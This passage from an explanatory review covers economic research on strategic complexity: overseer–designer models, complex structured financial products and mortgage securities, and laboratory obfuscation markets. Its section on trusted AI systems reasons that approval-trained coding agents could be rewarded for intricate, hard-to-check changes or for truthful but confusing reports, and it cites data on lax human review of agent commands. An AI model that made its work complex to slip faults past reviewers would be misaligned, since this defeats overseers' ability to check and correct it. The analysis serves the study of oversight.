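The model also predicts how quality and complexity change together. The table applies the paper's formulas to the same illustration, changing one assumption at a time. In the second row, the overseer loses half as much by refusing as by accepting a bad product, so her threshold falls to 0.25. In the third row, the designer earns 0.75 from an accepted good product instead of 0.3. In the last row, the overseer has about a 70 percent chance of finding another designer each time she refuses, which raises her threshold to 0.75.

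| | Products that are good | Products that designers complexify | Bad products that she accepts | Accepted products that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 56% | 44% | 22% | 19% |
| Refusal is costly | 30% | 70% | 22% | 41% |
| Closer alignment | 80% | 100% | 72% | 16% |
| More competition | 79% | 21% | 22% | 7% |

Asriyan and colleagues interpret a low threshold as high demand. An overseer who badly needs a product accepts it more readily, so designers make more bad ones. Her opinion of the products falls until it cancels out her greater willingness to accept them. Her false positive rate, the share of bad products that she accepts, is therefore 22 percent both before and after. An auditor who measured only that rate would miss that the share of accepted products that are bad had more than doubled.

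The paper applies this prediction to structured financial products, which the next section discusses, and to legislation. It cites research on Italy, where politicians proposed worse and more complex laws when the bureaucracy was less effective and they expected a short legislative session. Asriyan and colleagues suggest that pressure for reform made voters less selective. The pattern also fits a different explanation from the researchers who studied the laws, that these conditions made it harder for voters to tell which politicians were competent.

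Closer alignment between the designer and the overseer makes products better but also more complex. The overseer has more reason to trust the designer, so the designer has more reason to keep her from relying on a noisy signal. In the illustration, the share of bad products she accepts rises from 22 to 72 percent. Although the designer proposes fewer bad products, the ones she accepts rise from 10 to 14 percent of all proposals.

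Adding some designers who have no conflict of interest may achieve even less. Suppose half of all designers prefer to make good products and the overseer can't tell which ones they are. In the illustration, the other half respond by making good products only 12 percent of the time, so the overall share of good products stays at 56 percent. That share rises only when well-intentioned designers make up more than 56 percent of the total, and by then the others make only bad products. Once trust is high enough, well-intentioned designers also make their work more complex, for the same reason as anyone else with a good product.

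Competition makes products better and simpler because the overseer can turn down doubtful products more often and try another designer. A designer therefore does better by offering something she will want.

In Carlin's model, competition has the opposite effect. It leads firms to add complexity, because complexity makes them harder to compare with their rivals. In the model of Asriyan and colleagues, complexity obscures only the designer's own product, and the next designer is no harder to find or judge. Edwards's model falls between the two, because only some of his confused buyers avoid complex offers.

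Laboratory evidence gives some support to each side. Fehr and Wu (2025), in *Obfuscation in Competitive Markets*, found that complexity that added no value was hard to sustain because buyers avoided complex products. In *Price complexity in laboratory markets* (2024), a study by the US consumer finance regulator, the CFPB, more competition generally reduced the harm from complex prices but did not eliminate it. Neither experiment settles what would happen in a market for AI agents, where one agent's confusing work might also make other agents harder to evaluate.

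### Trusted AI systems

Asriyan and colleagues did not study AI, so applying their model to it is an inference. The most direct application is to an AI system with a good record. If an engineer has approved a hundred sound changes from a coding agent, she may reasonably trust the next one even if she can't follow it. A long, intricate change would then be more likely to win her approval than a clear one in which she might find something to question. Training the agent on her approval could therefore reward long, intricate changes.

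Improving the system would not necessarily remove this incentive. In the formulas, a smaller reward for accepted bad work has the same effect as a larger reward for accepted good work. If a developer penalised faults found after approval, the code might therefore become better but also more complex, and the engineer might catch a smaller share of the remaining faults.

The engineer can also decide how much effort to spend on checking. In an online appendix, Asriyan and colleagues let the overseer get a more accurate signal through more effort, and the effort required rises with complexity. The model still has the same five ranges, but it may have more than one equilibrium, so its predictions about demand and competition are less certain.

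Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, has a simpler model of this choice. A worker looks for a mistake in an AI system's draft, and if there is one, it takes her κ minutes on average to find it. Repairing it costs R minutes, and missing it costs c minutes later. If the draft is wrong with probability q, the time that she should spend checking is

κ × ln(q / q†), where q† = κ / (c − R).

If q is below q†, she shouldn't check at all. Otherwise the share of drafts that go out with a mistake is q†, however good the AI system is. A better system saves her time, but it does not make the final work more accurate until it is good enough to go unchecked.

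In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 and c is 600, so q† is 0.85 percent. A worker whose drafts are wrong 5 percent of the time should spend about 9 minutes checking each one. More complex work would mean a larger κ in this model, because κ is the time it takes to find a mistake. If κ were 10 minutes instead of 5, she should spend about 11 minutes checking, and twice as many mistakes would get through. At 30 minutes, she should accept every draft without checking. A designer could therefore get mistakes past a fully rational reviewer by making them slow enough to find, even though each one she misses takes ten hours of her time.

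Lijo also tested what happens when a reviewer trusts a system too much. One AI drafted briefs from company filings, with nine figures in each brief, and another AI model checked them. When Lijo told the reviewer that the drafter made mistakes a tenth as often as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5 percent of briefs instead of none. The experiment was small and used one AI model as the reviewer, so it is not direct evidence about people.

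Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides some evidence of how carefully people check an AI agent's actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command, and users approve 97 percent of these requests. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The testers may have cared less than usual about the damage because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic used the result to justify replacing these requests with an automated check. Even so, the low refusal rate suggests that people who are used to approving safe commands pay little attention to the next one.

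The dangerous commands were not hard to understand, though, so complexity did not cause these testers' failure. An agent that wanted their approval would have had little reason to add it. In the model, too, a designer gains from complexity only if the overseer would otherwise have acted on what she saw. The incentive should be strongest where people trust a system but still review its work. The same Anthropic users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude presented to them, so strategic complexity may be more likely to appear in plans than in individual commands.

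Keeping people attentive may also get more expensive as systems improve. Knowledge at Wharton's *When better AI makes oversight harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on the pay needed to motivate reviewers. As mistakes become rarer, reviewers spend more of their effort on work that turns out to be fine, and getting them to check consistently requires sharply higher pay.

### Costly refusals and competing systems

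An engineer has a lot to lose by refusing an AI agent's work if a release is due the next morning and nobody has time to write the code by hand. If the model is right, the engineer would then accept work more readily, and the agent would have less incentive to do it well. But AI can also make refusing easier, because an agent may produce a second attempt in minutes and the engineer doesn't have to worry about offending it. A company could help keep its reviewers willing to refuse by leaving time for another attempt.

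The prediction about competition applies best if an engineer judges one agent's change on its own merits and asks a different agent to try when she isn't satisfied. It applies less well if she has an hour to compare five changes. One long, confusing change then uses up time she needs for the others, as in models where complexity makes rivals harder to compare. Asking the same agent again is a weak alternative to asking a different one, because the next attempt may have the same faults.

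*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) proves a more optimistic result about competing AI systems. A user consults several systems that have information she lacks, and each system has its own objective. The proof requires that some weighted combination of these objectives, plus a constant, is close to hers. For example, suppose several medical AI systems each aim to help the patient recover, but each also favours its sponsor's drugs. If every drug company sponsors a system, the biases cancel out in the average. The doctor can then do about as well in equilibrium as she would with a single system that shared her goals, even if she uses only one of the competitors.

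*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the approach to many users. It finds that when providers tailor their systems to each user, competition for that user forces providers to reveal full information.

These results may not help with complexity, for two reasons. First, biases cancel out only if they point in different directions. If every coding agent gains when reviewers miss its faults, any average of their objectives has the same bias. Second, the user in Collina and colleagues' model can work out how well each system would serve her before she chooses one. An engineer may not be able to do this if all the systems are hard to check.

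### One decision or many

The overseer in Asriyan and colleagues' model decides once on each product and never learns about a particular designer from its past work. But an engineer may review the same agent's code hundreds of times, and if she later learns of faults in it, she can base her prior on the agent's record. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), which discusses AI agents that review scientific work, notes that an agent has no reputation to lose but that people can measure its record directly, for example by auditing a sample of its decisions.

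Building such a record takes a lot of work. In Lijo's example, a worker should stop checking once fewer than 0.85 percent of drafts contain a mistake. To be 95 percent confident that a system has reached that level, someone would have to check 352 drafts and find no mistakes. Audits also have to be more accurate than the original review, or the record will omit the faults that fooled the reviewer.

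Repetition can also make review worse. Anthropic's testers blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

Having several people or systems review the same work reduces noise, but perhaps by less than expected. With a prior of 0.9 and a noise of 0.4, the overseer would need six more "bad" signals than "good" ones before she rejected a product. This assumes the reviewers make mistakes independently. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that using another developer's model as a reviewer makes the reviewer's mistakes less correlated with the author's, but not independent of them. Adding reviewers won't help much if a change is confusing in a way that misleads all of them.

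### A designer that may not know what it has made

Asriyan and colleagues assume that the designer picks the quality of the product and knows it when deciding whether to make the product more complex. A bank usually knows what fees it charges, but a coding agent may not know whether its code works in every case, and it can't always choose to write good code.

It is also unclear whether an AI system earns more from approved bad work than from approved good work. A model trained on approval gets the same reward for an approved answer whether the answer is right or wrong. If it could produce either equally easily, it would earn more reward by giving right answers, since careful raters approve more of them. The assumption that bad work earns more makes more sense if right answers are harder to find, or if raters find wrong ones more pleasing.

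Where ability limits the quality of a system's work, the calculations with a fixed prior are a better guide than the full equilibrium. The system produces some mixture of good and bad work, and training affects how hard that work is to judge. Training could favour complexity in all of the system's work if reviewers trust it enough to accept what they can't follow, or simplicity if they reject such work. The system doesn't need to know which of its answers are wrong for either to happen, because when the prior is high or low enough, good and bad work benefit from the same choice.

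Reviewers may also be better at spotting needless complexity than the model allows. In the 2018 version, Asriyan and colleagues consider an overseer who sees exactly what the designer did to make the product simple or complex. With the same product and overseer, designers could then all simplify or all add complexity, because the overseer may treat any departure from the usual practice as a bad sign. An engineering team that expects short, readable changes could therefore keep getting them, while another team with equally skilled reviewers continues to accept long ones.

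A designer's knowledge of its product's quality matters most at intermediate levels of trust, where designers of good products simplify them and designers of bad products make them more complex. An AI system that can't tell its good work from its bad can't follow that pattern. Its faulty code may look just like its sound code, so an engineer who treated complexity as a warning would reject both at the same rate.

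## Complex financial products

A bank that writes an investment contract knows what each clause does and can calculate what the contract is worth, but its customers usually can't. Banks sell thousands of these contracts and publish their terms, so researchers can check whether the complicated ones earned banks more and left buyers worse off.

### An 8 percent return with conditions

A retail structured product is an investment that a bank sells to households. Its payout is set by a fixed formula, often based on a stock-market index. Célérier and Vallée (2016), in *Catering to investors through product complexity*, give the example of Fixeo, which the French bank Crédit Agricole sold in 2010. Fixeo lasts up to three years and is linked to the Euro Stoxx 50, an index of large companies in the euro area.

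After 18 months, the bank checks the index. If the index is at or above its starting level, Fixeo ends and pays 112 percent of the original investment. Otherwise it runs for the full three years. It then pays 124 percent if the index is at or above its starting level, and 100 percent if the index has fallen by no more than 40 percent. If the index has fallen further, the investor loses the same percentage as the index.

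Suppose that the index starts at 100 and an investor puts in €1,000.

| Index after 18 months | Index after three years | Investor receives |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | (Fixeo has ended) | €1,120 |
| 95 | 103 | €1,240 |
| 95 | 60 | €1,000 |
| 95 | 59 | €590 |

The headline rate of 8 percent is the yearly return in the best case. The investor earns no more than that even if the index rises by half in the first 18 months, and a final index of 59 instead of 60 costs her €410. In effect she is insuring the bank against a crash, and part of the 8 percent is her premium. To judge whether the premium is fair, she would have to estimate how likely each outcome is, much as a professional options trader does.

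### More conditions, higher mark-ups

Célérier and Vallée studied 53,541 structured products that banks in 16 European countries sold between 2002 and 2010, for a total of about €1.45 trillion. A data company had described every payoff formula in English in a consistent format, so a bank's own wordiness did not make its products look more complex. A computer program then counted the features and scenarios in each formula and the characters in its description. Fixeo has three features, four scenarios and 636 characters. Unigarant, a German product that guaranteed the original investment and paid half of any rise in the index, has one feature, one scenario and 226 characters. The average product had 2.5 features, and complexity rose by more than 15 percent over the period.

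Among otherwise similar products, each extra feature was associated with an advertised return 0.29 percentage points higher per year. Complex products were also more likely to expose buyers to losing their whole investment.

Célérier and Vallée estimated banks' mark-ups on 141 products based on the Euro Stoxx 50. The mark-up is the difference between a product's sale price and what it would cost the bank to cover its obligations by trading in the market. It averaged 0.76 percent of the investment per year and was 0.34 percentage points higher for each extra feature. The entry and management fees that banks disclosed did not rise with complexity. Banks therefore earned more from complex products through the mark-up, which customers could not see.

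Buyers of complex products also earned lower returns. Products that had matured returned an average of 2 percent a year, 1.7 percentage points less than a risk-free investment of the same length. Each extra feature was associated with a return that was lower by a further 0.40 points in the paper's table, or 0.58 in its text. The period included the 2008 crash, and the data left out many products, including all those that paid coupons before maturity. The mark-ups are better evidence because they don't depend on later market movements, but they come from a small sample, most of it from July 2009.

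Two other patterns suggest that banks were responding to the kind of customers they had and to falling interest rates. Savings banks, whose customers mostly have low or middle incomes, sold more complex products than commercial banks. When market interest rates fell by one percentage point, the gap between headline rates and market rates grew by 0.64 points, and products became more complex and riskier. Banks seem to have attached conditions to their products so that they could keep advertising returns that ordinary savings no longer paid.

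### Two nearly identical products

Buyers of complex products might have wanted something different from buyers of simple ones. Vokata (2024), in *Salient Attributes and Household Demand for Security Designs*, gets closer to ruling this out by comparing products that are nearly identical except for their conditions.

In one pair, the same bank issued two six-month products on the same day, based on the same company's stock. The simple one advertised a return of 9.5 percent and protected the buyer unless the stock ended more than 20 percent down. The other advertised 18 percent and protection against a fall of up to 35 percent, but that protection would disappear if the stock fell by more than 35 percent on any day before the end. If the stock started at 100, dropped to 60 and recovered to 90, the buyer of the simple product would get all her money back, while the buyer of the other would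 bear the 10 percent fall.

Vokata examined about 28,000 products sold in the United States between 2006 and 2015. Extra conditions raised headline returns by an average of 11 percentage points but did not raise the returns investors earned. Investors were still willing to pay 0.35 to 0.6 percentage points for each point the conditions added to the headline return. Vokata estimates that the total cost to investors was $1.6 billion over ten years. In her simulations, a rational investor with standard preferences would pay nothing for the higher headline return.

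The timing of sales helps to show that buyers were reacting to the headline rate rather than the product's value. Banks commonly fix the headline rate before they start selling a product. When the cost of providing the conditions changed before the rate was fixed, the rate changed and demand changed with it. Later changes in that cost altered the product's value but not its headline rate, and demand stayed the same.

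### Investors with analysts

Large institutions, which may be harder to mislead than households, also bought complex products without being paid for the extra risk. Ghent, Torous and Valkanov (2019), in *Complexity in Structured Finance*, studied mortgage-backed securities from the years before the financial crisis of 2007–9. An issuer creates these securities by pooling thousands of home loans and selling claims on the repayments in layers. The top layers receive money first and bear losses last. The issuer often keeps the bottom layer, which gets whatever remains.

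In a 2016 draft, Ghent and colleagues combined five measures of a deal's complexity into an index: the number of loan groups, the number of securities issued, the pages in the prospectus supplement, the pages on the loans and the pages on how money flows to each layer. The average deal had 16 securities and 147 pages, and the most complex had 68 securities and nearly 400 pages. The average number of securities in a deal rose from 11 in 1999 to 19 in 2006.

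More complex deals performed worse. In the published version, AAA-rated securities that were one standard deviation more complex had an 18 percent higher default rate and lower realised returns. The draft gives 17 percent, based on an increase of 6.2 percentage points on a default rate of 37 percent. Its broad definition of default includes any loss of principal by August 2013. In the draft, the result also held among deals from the same underwriter, so careless banks that always wrote complicated contracts can't explain it.

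Investors did not get a higher yield for this risk. In the draft, securities that were one standard deviation more complex had yields 0.01 points lower, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Investors did price some other risks that the ratings had missed, since securities that paid more than others with the same rating were more likely to default.

When Ghent and colleagues accounted for how many of the underlying loans ended in foreclosure, the effect of complexity on AAA securities barely changed, from 6.2 points to 6.1. Worse loans therefore don't seem to explain why these securities did worse in complex deals. An issuer with poor loans does need more elaborate arrangements to produce a safe top layer, which would be an innocent reason for complexity. But if those arrangements had worked, the top layer would have been as safe as in other deals.

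They suggest that complicated payment rules let money leak to the bottom layer while the loans were performing well, which left less to protect the top layer later. In a case they cite, the company that collected the loan payments also owned the bottom layer. It changed the terms of overdue loans so they counted as up to date, which released millions of dollars to that layer.

The evidence comes from one crash. Few people in the industry expected house prices to fall so far, and complex deals may have been unusually sensitive to such a fall. A yield that looks too low in hindsight could have been reasonable given what people knew in 2006.

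In Asriyan and colleagues' model, designers offer worse and more complex products when buyers are eager, which could explain why complexity rose during the boom. The model explains the yields less well, because a rational overseer who knew that complex deals tended to be worse would have demanded a higher return on them.

### Bad loans that no buyer could find

Those investors could have read the prospectus more carefully, but careful reading would not be enough for the contracts described in *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012). In the paper's model, buyers can see which loans go into which product and have the right statistical model of the risks, but they still have no known way to tell whether the seller has cheated them.

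The idea resembles a trick from cryptography. Anyone can multiply 7,019 by 5,683 to get 39,888,977, but finding the two factors from the product takes longer. If the factors have a thousand digits each, no ordinary computer can find them, so the person who did the multiplication knows the answer to a problem that nobody else can solve.

In a small example of their construction, a bank has 1,000 classes of 100 loans each. A class might consist of loans to people in one region with similar credit scores. In 40 of the classes, every loan will default. In the others, each loan has a 50 percent chance of defaulting. The bank knows which classes are bad, but buyers know only roughly how many to expect. The bank creates 1,000 products, each containing 100 loans from different classes. A product pays a fixed sum unless more than 65 of its loans default, in which case it pays nothing.

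If the bank distributes the loans at random, a typical product gets four bad loans and has about 52 defaults. Only about three of the 1,000 products fail. Mixing the loans makes the bad ones almost harmless, which is the usual argument for bundling loans.

The bank could instead put 30 bad loans into each of 100 products and scatter the rest among the other 900. Each of the 100 rigged products has 65 defaults on average, and nearly half of the 100 fail. In total, about 46 products fail instead of three, so the bank pays out less on the same loans.

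To catch this, a buyer could draw a grid with a row for each class and a column for each product, and mark every square where a product contains a loan from that class. The marks would be spread evenly if no products were rigged, but rigging puts too many of them where the 40 bad rows cross the 100 rigged columns. The buyer doesn't know which rows and columns those are, and can't try every possibility because there are more than 10^71 ways to choose 40 rows out of 1,000.

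In a grid this small, a computer could take a shortcut, because the bad classes appear in the same products unusually often. This pattern becomes fainter as the products grow. With 100 loans in a product, the bank needs 30 bad ones, or 30 percent, to raise the average number of defaults to the threshold. With 10,000 loans and an equally cautious threshold, it needs 300, or only 3 percent.

Arora and colleagues assume that, for large portfolios within certain limits, no efficient algorithm can distinguish a rigged grid from a random one. This is a version of the planted dense subgraph problem, which other researchers had proposed as a basis for encryption. Healthy Algorithms' *Dense-Subset Break-the-Bank Challenge*, a blog post about the paper, points out that the assumption concerns typical random grids rather than worst cases. This matters because a common reply to such results is that computers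 often solve supposedly hard problems in practice.

The assumption was consistent with the best algorithms known in 2012. It remains unproved, and proving it would also settle whether P equals NP, the central open question about which problems computers can solve efficiently. Later computer science research has relied on closely related assumptions. A better algorithm would limit how much a seller could hide, though it would not necessarily overturn the result.

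In some versions of the model, buyers can't prove that the bank cheated even after the loans have defaulted. They see poor returns, which the bank can blame on bad luck. Arora and colleagues acknowledge in a shorter account that this also makes the theory hard to test on historical data. The result shows that a seller could cheat in this way, but it isn't evidence that any bank did.

In the example, the trap does so much damage because the 66th default wipes out the whole payment. A more common contract limits the damage by subtracting each default beyond the threshold from the payment, so the bad loans can never cost buyers more than those loans would have been worth. If each class has C loans, honest bundling reduces the cost of the bad loans to roughly 1/C of what buyers would lose by owning the loans directly, while a hidden trap raises it to roughly 1/√C. With 100 loans per class, those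 figures are 1 percent and 10 percent. A trap does more damage when all-or-nothing products are bundled into further all-or-nothing products. Done honestly, this removes almost all the cost of the bad loans, but a trap can destroy a large part of the portfolio's value.

Arora and colleagues also show that ideas from computer science can make contracts tamperproof in their simple setting. Their construction suggests a more basic safeguard as well: stopping the bank from choosing where the loans go. If an independent party assigned them by lottery, the bank could not concentrate the bad ones.

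People who review AI-written code could face a similar limit. If finding a fault required an infeasible calculation, neither more time nor a stronger checking tool would expose it, and the reviewer would have to restrict the form of the code. However, the AI system would need to have information that the reviewer lacks, just as the bank knows which loans are bad.

### Innocent explanations

Economists have traditionally explained complex products as suiting the needs of particular buyers. Ghent and colleagues tested one version of this explanation, in which issuers divide the loans in a deal into groups to satisfy different investors. The groups should then differ from each other, but loans varied much less between groups in the same deal than between deals. Issuers did tailor some groups to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored mortgage companies, which bought securities backed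 by loans below a certain size. Leaving these securities out of the analysis made little difference to the link between complexity and default.

Tailoring is also a weak explanation for the European products. Many of the added features have no clear effect on a product's risk, so it is hard to say which need they meet. And if complexity reflected what customers wanted, the savings banks' customers would have to have the most intricate preferences about risk.

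Some complexity does help buyers, though. Calvet, Célérier and colleagues, a group that includes both researchers from the European study, found that products with a guarantee on the original investment led cautious households to take more financial risk, and that the households least willing to take risk gained most. An earlier version of their paper found that structured products brought more people into the stock market, especially from relatively poor households. Savings banks therefore have a legitimate reason to sell such products.

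However, a useful guarantee does not justify every condition attached to it. Crédit Agricole's Jayanne 4, which collected more than €2 billion in 2007, guaranteed the original investment after eight years. Its return depended on the worst performer among four stock indices and on an average of readings taken every six months. It paid 1.8 percent a year, and nervous savers may have valued the guarantee during the 2008 crash. But Unigarant also guaranteed savers' money, and its formula can be stated in one sentence. To show that Jayanne's extra conditions were there for savers' benefit, the bank would have to explain what they added.

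Vokata (2022) notes that researchers cannot observe how much each buyer valued a product, which makes it difficult to prove that expensive and complex products exploit people. Her matched pair of products weakens the defence that buyers valued the products enough to justify the price, because a buyer who wanted exposure to that stock could have had it without the extra condition. Someone might still prefer the riskier version, but the simulations suggest that a rational investor would not pay the extra fee for it.

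Tax could explain some complexity, since governments may tax a bank deposit differently from a fund or a life-insurance policy with the same payoff. But when Célérier and Vallée compared products of the same legal form in the same country, complex products still advertised higher headline rates. This makes tax less likely as a general explanation, although a particular feature might still have a tax advantage.

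Hedging is a more serious problem for the mark-up estimates. A bank that sells an unusual payoff has to protect itself against the risk, and if this costs more than Célérier and Vallée's pricing model assumes, part of the apparent profit is really an expense. The researchers reduced this problem by choosing products based on a heavily traded index. Banks also use some structured products to borrow money from their customers. Of the 141 products, 27 seemed to lose money for the bank, but only two still seemed to once the researchers allowed for the value of this borrowing.

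Aghamolla and Smith (2022) note in *Strategic complexity in disclosure* that company managers use complex disclosures to obscure in some cases and to inform in others. A long prospectus, for example, may contain details that a skilled investor needs. But the longer mortgage prospectuses were associated with more defaults, which suggests that their length did not mainly reflect openness.

### Evidence about intent

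None of these datasets records why a bank designed a product the way it did. In their draft, Ghent and colleagues conclude that issuers use complexity strategically, but acknowledge that they have no "direct evidence regarding the underwriters' intent". The published version of the European study, *Catering to Investors Through Security Design* (2017), describes complexity as a by-product of banks' efforts to attract customers who want high returns. A bank can fund an advertised return of 8 percent, when ordinary savings pay 3, by adding conditions under which it pays less. Those conditions make the product more complex even if nobody at the bank wants to confuse customers.

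The bank still benefits from the confusion. Vokata's results suggest that buyers would not pay for the higher headline rates if they understood the extra conditions in the products she studied. A bank could plan such a design or arrive at it by repeating whatever sold well. Banks in Europe appear to have added features to existing formulas while gradually withdrawing simpler products.

The right remedy depends on why banks make their products complex. If complexity is a by-product of competing on headline rates, requiring banks to advertise a more realistic figure could remove much of the reason for it. But a bank that sets out to confuse people may respond by confusing them about the new figure instead.

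Evidence of a plan has to come from people and records. In 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that Goldman Sachs had worked with Paulson, an investor betting against the housing market, to select particularly bad mortgages for a product called Abacus. Arora and colleagues recount that two banks that bought it without knowing how Goldman had selected the mortgages lost almost $1 billion within months. The allegation concerned who had chosen the mortgages and what the buyers knew about it, and measuring the contract's complexity would not have revealed either.

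## Laboratory markets where sellers choose how complex to be

In a laboratory market, the experimenter decides what every product is worth and pays the buyers accordingly. If sellers add complexity that leaves this value unchanged, they can't be tailoring the product to anyone. Outside the laboratory, a bank can defend a complex product by saying that its customers wanted the extra conditions. The experimenter can also run the same market without letting sellers add complexity and see what changes.

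### One price or sixteen

The CFPB ran markets of this kind at Gettysburg College with 216 participants, with an average age of about 20. In each round, two sellers offered identical objects to two buyers. An object cost the seller 100 tokens to produce and was worth 800 to the buyer. Participants exchanged tokens for dollars at 550 to the dollar and earned about $30 each.

In some markets, each seller stated a single price. In others, sellers could split the price into up to 8 or 16 sub-prices, which buyers had to add up themselves. Buyers paid the total, so 240 tokens in one sub-price was the same offer as 240 tokens spread over 16. Sellers could still make the price clear by putting all of it in one sub-price and setting the rest to zero.

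Most sellers instead made their prices nearly as complex as they could. On the CFPB's measure of complexity, which is based on how varied a seller's sub-prices were, they reached about 90 percent of the maximum with 8 sub-prices and about 80 percent with 16.

| | One price | 8 sub-prices | 16 sub-prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average price asked | 181 | 266 | 293 |
| Average price paid | 159 | 236 | 272 |
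| Choices of the dearer offer | 1.2% | 12.3% | 17.8% |

In theory, competition should have driven prices down to about 100 in all three cases. With 16 sub-prices instead of one, sellers' profits almost tripled and buyers were about 18 percent worse off.

Most buyers still found the cheaper offer, and they paid more mainly because that offer had also become more expensive. The CFPB fitted a model to buyers' choices to see why sellers didn't undercut each other. If a rival asks 101 tokens, a seller who matches or beats that price earns next to nothing. In the 16-price market, the seller does better by asking 115, making the price as complex as possible and hoping that a buyer adds it up wrongly. If the rival's price is high and complex, the seller does best with a lower, simpler one. Prices therefore neither settle near cost nor keep rising.

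Buyers did not make fewer mistakes with experience, even though they saw both sellers' total prices after every round. With 16 sub-prices, their mistakes became slightly more common. Scores on a short numeracy test did not predict who made mistakes. A deadline can't explain the mistakes either, because nothing happened when the 60-second timer ran out.

The sellers may have been less calculating than their prices suggest. They could press a button that scattered the total price across the boxes at random, so a complex price took less effort than a carefully arranged one. The CFPB added the button because sellers in an earlier version had spent a long time typing in sub-prices. Those sellers had varied their sub-prices without it, and the button imitated that variation. Still, because the button made complexity so easy, the 80 and 90 percent figures are weak evidence of how much complexity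 each seller wanted.

### Mistakes that raise everyone's price

High prices in a laboratory do not prove that buyers are confused, since the CFPB's buyers paid 159 tokens for something that cost 100 even with single prices. In *Buyer confusion and market prices*, Kalayci and Potters (2011) used a stricter comparison, between markets with human buyers and markets where the buyers were computer programs that never made mistakes. Sellers offered goods of different quality and chose how many attributes to list for each. Extra attributes were free and did not change a good's value, but they made that value harder to work out. Human buyers made more mistakes when goods had more attributes, and prices were higher. Prices and profits were also higher with human buyers than with the programs.

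A buyer's mistake may cost her little, but if enough buyers make mistakes, sellers have less reason to cut prices, so careful buyers pay more too.

In the model behind the experiment, the seller of the better good can also gain by adding confusion. Suppose one good is worth 30 more than the other and neither costs anything to make. If buyers see this clearly, the better seller charges 30 and takes the whole market. Now suppose each seller can make buyers misjudge the difference by up to 15 in either direction, the two effects add up, and every error in the resulting range is equally likely. The worse seller adds as much confusion as it can, because some buyers will then choose its good by mistake. The better seller then earns about 21 per buyer if it keeps its good simple and about 27 if it adds its own 15, because the extra confusion lets it charge 40 instead of 25. Both are less than the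 30 it would earn if neither seller added confusion. If each seller could add only 5, the better one would keep its good simple and sell to every buyer.

More competition lowered prices in the CFPB's second experiment, which had 192 participants. When sellers stated single prices, buyers paid an average of 206 tokens with two sellers and 126 with four. With 16 sub-prices, they paid 348 and 165. Complexity raised prices by 69 percent with two sellers and 31 percent with four, although statistical tests did not confirm that its effect depended on the number of sellers.

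Buyers, however, made more mistakes when there were more sellers. When each offer had 16 sub-prices, they missed the cheapest offer 14 percent of the time with two sellers and 28 percent with four, when they had up to 64 numbers to add up. An engineer comparing changes from several coding agents could have the same trouble.

Kalayci (2011), in *Essays in Behavioral Industrial Organization*, also found lower prices with three sellers than with two. Each seller used about the same amount of complexity in both cases, whereas Carlin's model predicts that competition will increase it.

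### True reports that are hard to read

The CFPB's sellers set their prices and chose how to present them. In *Complex Disclosure*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2018) studied only the choice of presentation. They recruited 294 people aged 25 or under, most of them undergraduates, to play 30 rounds in pairs at Harvard Business School. In each round, a computer gave one player, the sender, a secret number from 1 to 10, and the other player, the receiver, had to guess it. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when the guess was high.

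The sender decided only how many numbers the report would contain, from 1 to 20, and could not lie or stay silent. The computer then drew that many whole numbers between −10 and 10 that added up to the secret number. A sender with a 3 could therefore report a plain 3 or a table of 20 positive and negative numbers that added up to 3. The receiver had 60 seconds to respond and could not use paper or a calculator.

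Senders used five numbers or fewer in only 43 percent of reports and 15 or more in 38 percent, although the logic of unravelling implies that every sender with a secret number above 1 should have reported it plainly. Senders with bad news chose complexity most often. Those with a secret number of 1 used at least 15 numbers 73 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for those with a 5 and 9 percent for those with a 10.

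The median guess was correct for every secret number, but mistakes on complex reports tended to favour the sender. When a report contained 20 numbers, the secret number averaged 3.5 and the guess averaged 4.1. Part of this gap arose because the computer guessed at random for receivers who ran out of time. Without those cases, receivers still guessed about half a point too high.

Both players saw the secret number and the guess after each round. Receivers' average error on reports of 15 or more numbers fell from 1.27 in the first ten rounds to 1.00 in the last ten. Senders whose secret number was 10 learned to shorten their reports, from an average of 5.8 numbers to 2.5, while those with a 1 lengthened theirs from 14.5 to 16. In separate sessions without feedback, receivers' errors on complex reports were about the same size. In the same researchers' experiment on silence, by contrast, repeated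 feedback moved players towards full disclosure.

Receivers mostly understood that a complex report tended to mean a low secret number. When the researchers asked them after the last round, they estimated that the secret number behind reports of 16 to 20 numbers had averaged 2.5. The true average was 3.6, so they were, if anything, too suspicious. But when they saw such reports during the game, their guesses averaged 4.2.

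Jin and colleagues think overconfidence explains much of this. Suppose a receiver adds up 20 numbers and gets 7. Only about 5 percent of the reports with 15 or more numbers came from senders with a 7, while 56 percent came from senders with a 1, 2 or 3. She should consider that she may have added wrongly, but if she is too sure of her arithmetic, she will guess 7. On a test of four such sums, 34 percent of participants got all four right, but 42 percent believed they had. A model that included this overconfidence fitted receivers' guesses much better than one in which some receivers failed to see complexity as a bad sign.

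This kind of overconfidence removes a safeguard in Asriyan and colleagues' model, where the overseer knows how unreliable her own reading is. With a prior of 0.2 and noise of 0.4, she rejects everything. If she wrongly believes the noise is 0.05, she accepts whenever the product looks good to her, and 40 percent of bad products get through. Similarly, an engineer who is suspicious of long changes in general may still approve one she thinks she has understood.

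Every report in the experiment was true, so a duty to tell the truth did not protect the receivers. A coding agent could likewise describe its change accurately but at such length that the engineer misreads it. Jin and colleagues conclude that requiring simplicity can matter as much as requiring truthfulness.

### Complexity that comes with something useful

Buyers can make complexity unprofitable by avoiding it, but they have less reason to do so when complex products are often better. Fehr and Wu compared the two situations in markets where six sellers offered phones to ten buyers over 20 rounds. Sellers could add up to six extras, each with its own value and price. Buyers saw the basic price immediately but had to click to reveal each extra, one at a time, and each second of searching cost them money.

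When the extras added nothing to the total gains from trade, complexity stayed high in half of the markets and sellers there kept a substantial share of the gains. In the other half, buyers avoided complex phones, complexity declined and almost all the gains went to buyers.

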